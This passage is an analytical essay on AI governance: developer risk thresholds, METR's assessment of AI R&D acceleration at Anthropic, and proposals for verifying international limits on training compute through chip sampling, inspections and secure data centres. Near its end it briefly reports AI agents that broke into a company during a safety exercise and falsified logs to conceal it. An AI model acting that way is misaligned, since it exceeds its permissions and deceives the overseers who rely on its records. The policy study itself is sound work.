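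Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how much the choice of rule can matter. The company planned to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said its models had not reached this threshold. Anthropic then let METR examine the claim from inside the company for 11 weeks.

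The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration, but not all, to AI. The range includes the threshold of 2, so the measurement cannot establish whether Anthropic had crossed it. A developer that waits for proof would say that it had not crossed the threshold, while one that follows the precautionary rule would act as though it had. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

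Readers can do little to check either view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much".

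### Whether thresholds give enough warning

The case for relying on thresholds is that a developer can set them well below the dangerous level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours, the developer must act at 10 hours, and horizons double every four months, close to the rate AISI calculated from METR's results. The developer has two doublings, or eight months, to prepare. If its evaluations understate the horizon by a factor of two, it still has four months. It will test several models during that time, so one bad evaluation need not be disastrous. Tests also tend to overstate how well models do in real work, so the developer is more likely to act too early than too late.

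This argument holds only if evaluation errors are small compared with the safety margin. In the same example, a fourfold error would use up all eight months. The rate of progress can also change. In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons for cybersecurity tasks were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. A developer that had planned for eight-month doublings would have had less than 60 per cent of the time it expected.

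A wider margin would help, but false alarms can also do harm. Stronger restrictions can keep useful abilities from the people who defend computer networks as well as from attackers. For example, OpenAI planned to offer the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests, but only to a small group with separate approval.

A more serious objection is that developers may test too late. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and METR found that they were better than any model the public had seen. Employees who used the most capable one told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, which is probably an overestimate. For a threshold about AI research, the danger begins when a developer starts using a model internally. If the evaluation waited until public release, the model would already have helped build its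 successor.

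## How much assurance limits on AI development would need

Besides testing finished AI models, governments could agree to limit how developers train them. Each side would then have to decide how sure it must be that the other is complying. Researchers who design verification for such agreements often start from nuclear arms control, but most borrow from treaties that count missiles or nuclear material, and few from the test ban.

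### What the proposals take from nuclear treaties

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) draws most directly on the test ban. Baker reviewed treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on the American and Soviet arsenals, and test bans, and assessed how well the strongest monitoring system for each kind of treaty had performed. He found no known major failures in these systems, which include the IMS, though he could not count tests that nobody detected.

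Inspections of civilian nuclear sites may be more instructive for AI. Inspectors checked declared sites but repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the system. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would have the same weakness. Baker also notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, so he advises governments to build an incomplete system early and leave room to expand it.

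The other proposals draw on different treaties. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the random missile inspections of the START treaties as models. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point to the INF Treaty, which achieved high certainty through years of negotiation and a narrow focus on one kind of activity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and modelled its preamble on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

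This preference makes sense because a training run sends out no signal comparable to the waves from an underground explosion, which cross borders whether or not the host cooperates. Harack and colleagues think that even spying is unlikely to give a state reliable knowledge of all the computations in a rival's data centres, so the state needs the rival's cooperation.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a basic difference between nuclear and AI verification. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, while nobody has a comparable way to detect in advance that an AI system will do harm. The proposals for limiting AI development avoid this problem by measuring computing hardware, which is physical and countable. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues,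 2025) acknowledges that even if inspectors could prove that a developer had trained a model with fewer than some number of operations, somebody would still have to show that such a limit reduces the risk.

### What inspectors would count

The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. It equals the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time. Nvidia's H100 chip, which several proposals use as a reference, performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Two thousand of them running at full speed for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations.

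The MIRI draft sets the lowest limits. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The ban on further training of an existing model starts at 10²³ operations. The draft also prohibits any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Scher and colleagues argue that the limit on clusters would make an illegally large run on unmonitored chips impractically slow. A legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s running at full speed would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But it would pass the two lower limits much sooner, reaching 10²² in about a week and 10²³ in 73 days.

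To find larger clusters, the draft relies on sales records, power consumption, intelligence, tips from insiders and inspections of suspicious sites. Power use should help reveal a big data centre, but a cluster of a few dozen chips would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary office building.

Shavit proposes to inspect a random sample of chips. At random times, each chip would save a copy of the part of the model in its memory and record a hash of it, a short code that serves as a fingerprint. The owner would also have to keep a record of how it trained each model. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from the sampled chips and check whether the owner's records explain them. If a share q of the chips carries evidence of an illegal run, inspectors who want a probability p of finding at least one such chip must sample

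s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q).

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses about 3,800 of them for a month, enough for a run of about 10²⁵ operations. Each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, so about 5 per cent of the 3,800 would hold no evidence by chance. About 3.6 per cent of the company's chips would then hold evidence, and inspectors would have to sample about 63 chips a month for a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. For a run the size of the one that produced GPT-3 in 2020, about 3 × 10²³ operations, they would need some 24,000 samples a year.

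Shavit calculates that about 232 inspectors would be enough to catch a training run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit assumes that the world has 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and that each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year. The calculation also covers only runs at least twice as large as the legal limit, because a copy saved during a run is not evidence of a violation until the run has passed that limit.

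Baker and colleagues concentrate on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They divide the work into checking that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and checking that no undeclared computing exists. They propose six layers of evidence:

1. security features built into the chips
2. devices that intercept the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
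4. programmes for whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

A power meter can help to show whether the declared work accounts for all the activity in the building, though not what a chip is computing.

Harack and colleagues deliberately assume conditions that make verification hard: developers can spread one training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, and the agreement must cover even secret military and intelligence work. Under these assumptions, they conclude that states cannot verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

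| Proposal | What inspectors would monitor | Hidden project it aims to catch | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Logs on chips, training records, chip sales | A run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere, with 90% probability within 30 days | Inspectors know where the chips are and can detect tampering |
| Scher and colleagues | Chips, training runs, researchers | A cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | States can find existing chips and restrict research |
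| Baker and colleagues | Chips, data traffic, power use, staff | Thousands of chips running for months | Engineers solve the open problems with chips and sensors |
| Harack and colleagues | Computations in large and small data centres | No single size | Five years of serious effort |

Shavit's figure comes closest to a seismic detection threshold because it combines a size with a probability. But it is less well supported than the IMS thresholds, which are based on a working network and recordings of real explosions.

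### Why a fixed limit misses more each year

A one-kiloton explosion shakes the ground as strongly today as it did in 1996, and better instruments have made it easier to detect. Training runs behave differently. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to produce a model of the same ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that first took C₀ operations takes

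C₀ / gᵗ

after t years. The table starts with a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations and shows how long 16 H100s at full speed would need to reproduce it.

| Years later | Operations if g = 3 | Time on 16 H100s | Operations if g = 6 | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 20 years | 10²⁵ | 20 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 years | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 years | 2.8 × 10²³ | 7 months |
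| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 9 months | 4.6 × 10²² | 34 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 3 months | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 6 days |

At the slower rate, the compute needed to reach the capability falls below the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban after a little more than two years. At the faster rate, this takes about 15 months, and within four years the training needs no approval. These times are approximate, since real training runs do not use chips at full speed and a large model may not fit into the memory of 16 chips.

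The threefold rate is the historical average that Scher and colleagues use, and the sixfold rate illustrates faster progress. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2. A jump like that could undermine a limit with little warning. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer when people use it, which a limit on training does not cover.

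Baker suggested updating the limit as algorithms improve. The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body lower a limit immediately for 30 days. The United States and China, the first members of the draft's governing council, would both have to agree to keep it lower for longer. But lower limits mean more to monitor. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the permitted cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to five after one year and to less than one after three. Shavit's 232 inspectors would have to increase to about 2,100 after two years, even if the number of chips stayed the same.

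Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban the research that makes training more efficient. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. This is probably the hardest part of their plan to verify, because a small group can develop a new algorithm and hide it more easily than it could hide a building full of chips.

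Shavit is less worried about the drift. He thinks society may most need time to adapt to frontier models, and he expects the largest training runs to remain detectable with few samples. This is a reasonable answer if the main danger comes from abilities that nobody has had before, but it does not help with an ability that stays dangerous once smaller training runs can produce it, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

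### Secrecy, cost and small projects

Developers and governments would worry that inspectors might steal models or military secrets. A seismic station poses much less of this risk because it sits far from the weapon and records only ground motion. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack works, describes an ideal scheme as one that shows compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure.

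Harack and colleagues propose to come close to this with a data centre that both sides build and guard together. The inspected state would first hand over fingerprints of its data and programs. It would later send the encrypted data to the centre, and the fingerprints would show whether it had changed anything. The centre's computers would run the inspectors' tests and release only the result. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues again that such tools could make AI rules credible without exposing state or company secrets.

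The proposal depends on computer security that does not yet exist. Harack and colleagues concede that few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states. Even a detailed record of a chip's power use can leak data, and nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Human inspectors would bring better judgment, but nobody can erase their memory afterwards, so Harack and colleagues suggest that in an extreme case they might have to live in isolation for years.

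Baker answers the secrecy objection with precedent. Nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. This shows that rivals can accept intrusive inspections when they care enough about the result. He grants that governments gave AI security a fairly low priority when he wrote.

He roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than for nuclear non-proliferation, provided that the rules cover only large-scale training in data centres. The limits themselves would be a larger burden. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. Someone who doubts their view of the danger has little reason to accept those losses, even if inspections are cheap.

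The most serious technical objection is that small projects could escape detection. Companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the security features that Shavit's plan needs, and governments may be unable to find them all. Developers could use these chips or ordinary graphics chips, so his system could not detect training runs below a certain size. Modifying an existing model takes relatively little computing power, and once somebody has trained a dangerous model, others can copy it without leaving a trace.

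Shavit replies that a system able to catch every small project would have to monitor people's personal computers, which he considers unacceptable. He would accept missing some small projects and concentrate on the large training runs that create the most dangerous models. Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to large-scale computing partly for the same reason.

### Three standards of assurance

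A government could demand proof that verification works before it accepts any limit. This standard resembles the reasonable-doubt rule Warner applied to the test ban in 1999. For AI, applying it would mean waiting for years. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the chip and sensor layers until research makes substantial progress, although interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner.

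Scher and colleagues have the strongest reason to demand proof, because they compare the danger of a single superintelligence, built by anyone, to that of a mass nuclear exchange. They still want limits soon, arguing that more chips and secret facilities would make later verification harder and that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. They admit that it is hard to say how well their measures would work. Like Albright in 1999, they compare an imperfect agreement with having none. Their comparison depends heavily on their assumption of a chance of human extinction of around 10 per cent, which they say many experts accept.

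Another standard, close to the one Nitze applied to missiles, is to detect a violation in time to respond. Baker similarly writes that states must catch violators "quickly and reliably". But AI may leave much less time than nuclear testing. A state usually needs several tests to develop a new strategic weapon, while a single training run can produce a finished model. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in little more than a day, so inspectors who sample chips once a month would probably find out too late.

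Shavit proposes setting the alarm at a fraction of the legal limit and sampling continuously. Harack and colleagues describe a stricter method that keeps the chips locked until inspectors have approved the training plan. Both depend on knowing where the chips are, and neither would stop a state that openly left the agreement and used the chips it already had. Scher and colleagues consider the objection that governments should dismantle the chips and the factories, so that a state that broke out of the agreement would need a decade or more to rebuild, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

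The third standard accepts a check that will miss some violations if it makes everyone safer. Harack and colleagues write that "no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable". They imagine a flawless system that covers 80 per cent of a state's computing hardware, and say that whether the other 20 per cent matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. It also depends on how much hardware the state has. The unmonitored fifth would need well over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations if the state has 1,000 H100s, but only 14 hours if it has a million.

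Several imperfect checks can add up to a strong one. If each of the six layers had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, together they would expose it 88 per cent of the time. But the layers may fail together, because a state that can keep its staff loyal and silent might defeat the whistleblower programme, the interviews and foreign spies. If those three layers counted as one, the combined chance would fall to 76 per cent. If the chip and sensor layers also didn't work, it would fall to 30 per cent.

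How reliably an agreement must detect violations depends on its purpose. A rule requiring developers to test large models before release is useful even if some evade it, because the others still run the tests. A ban that fails if one project succeeds needs much better detection.

### What companies and governments have agreed to

The 2026 commitments fit the third standard best. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to have outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. METR's assessment at Anthropic showed the value of such access, but it also showed the secrecy problem, because the company kept much of the best evidence out of the published report. Evaluators inside one company cannot tell whether another company or a government is running a secret project. The pledges are also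 voluntary, so they give a rival state little assurance.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* takes up the "Pacing the Frontier" letter's call for governments to support tools that "help humanity deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It argues that verification would let the United States and China slow down together without having to trust each other. The two governments have not agreed to do so. After their September summit they announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry gave much the same account, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports.

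US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted him as expecting the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. This could help each side test its own models better, but would not show either side what the other had built. None of these announcements mentions limits on development or inspections.

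Even the incident channel needs a threshold for which incidents to share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

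Under the test-ban treaty, states similarly make voluntary reports of large chemical explosions, and seismometers can often show whether a state has left one out. No outside instrument would record an incident that stayed inside a closed data centre, and the data centre's own records may be unreliable. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.
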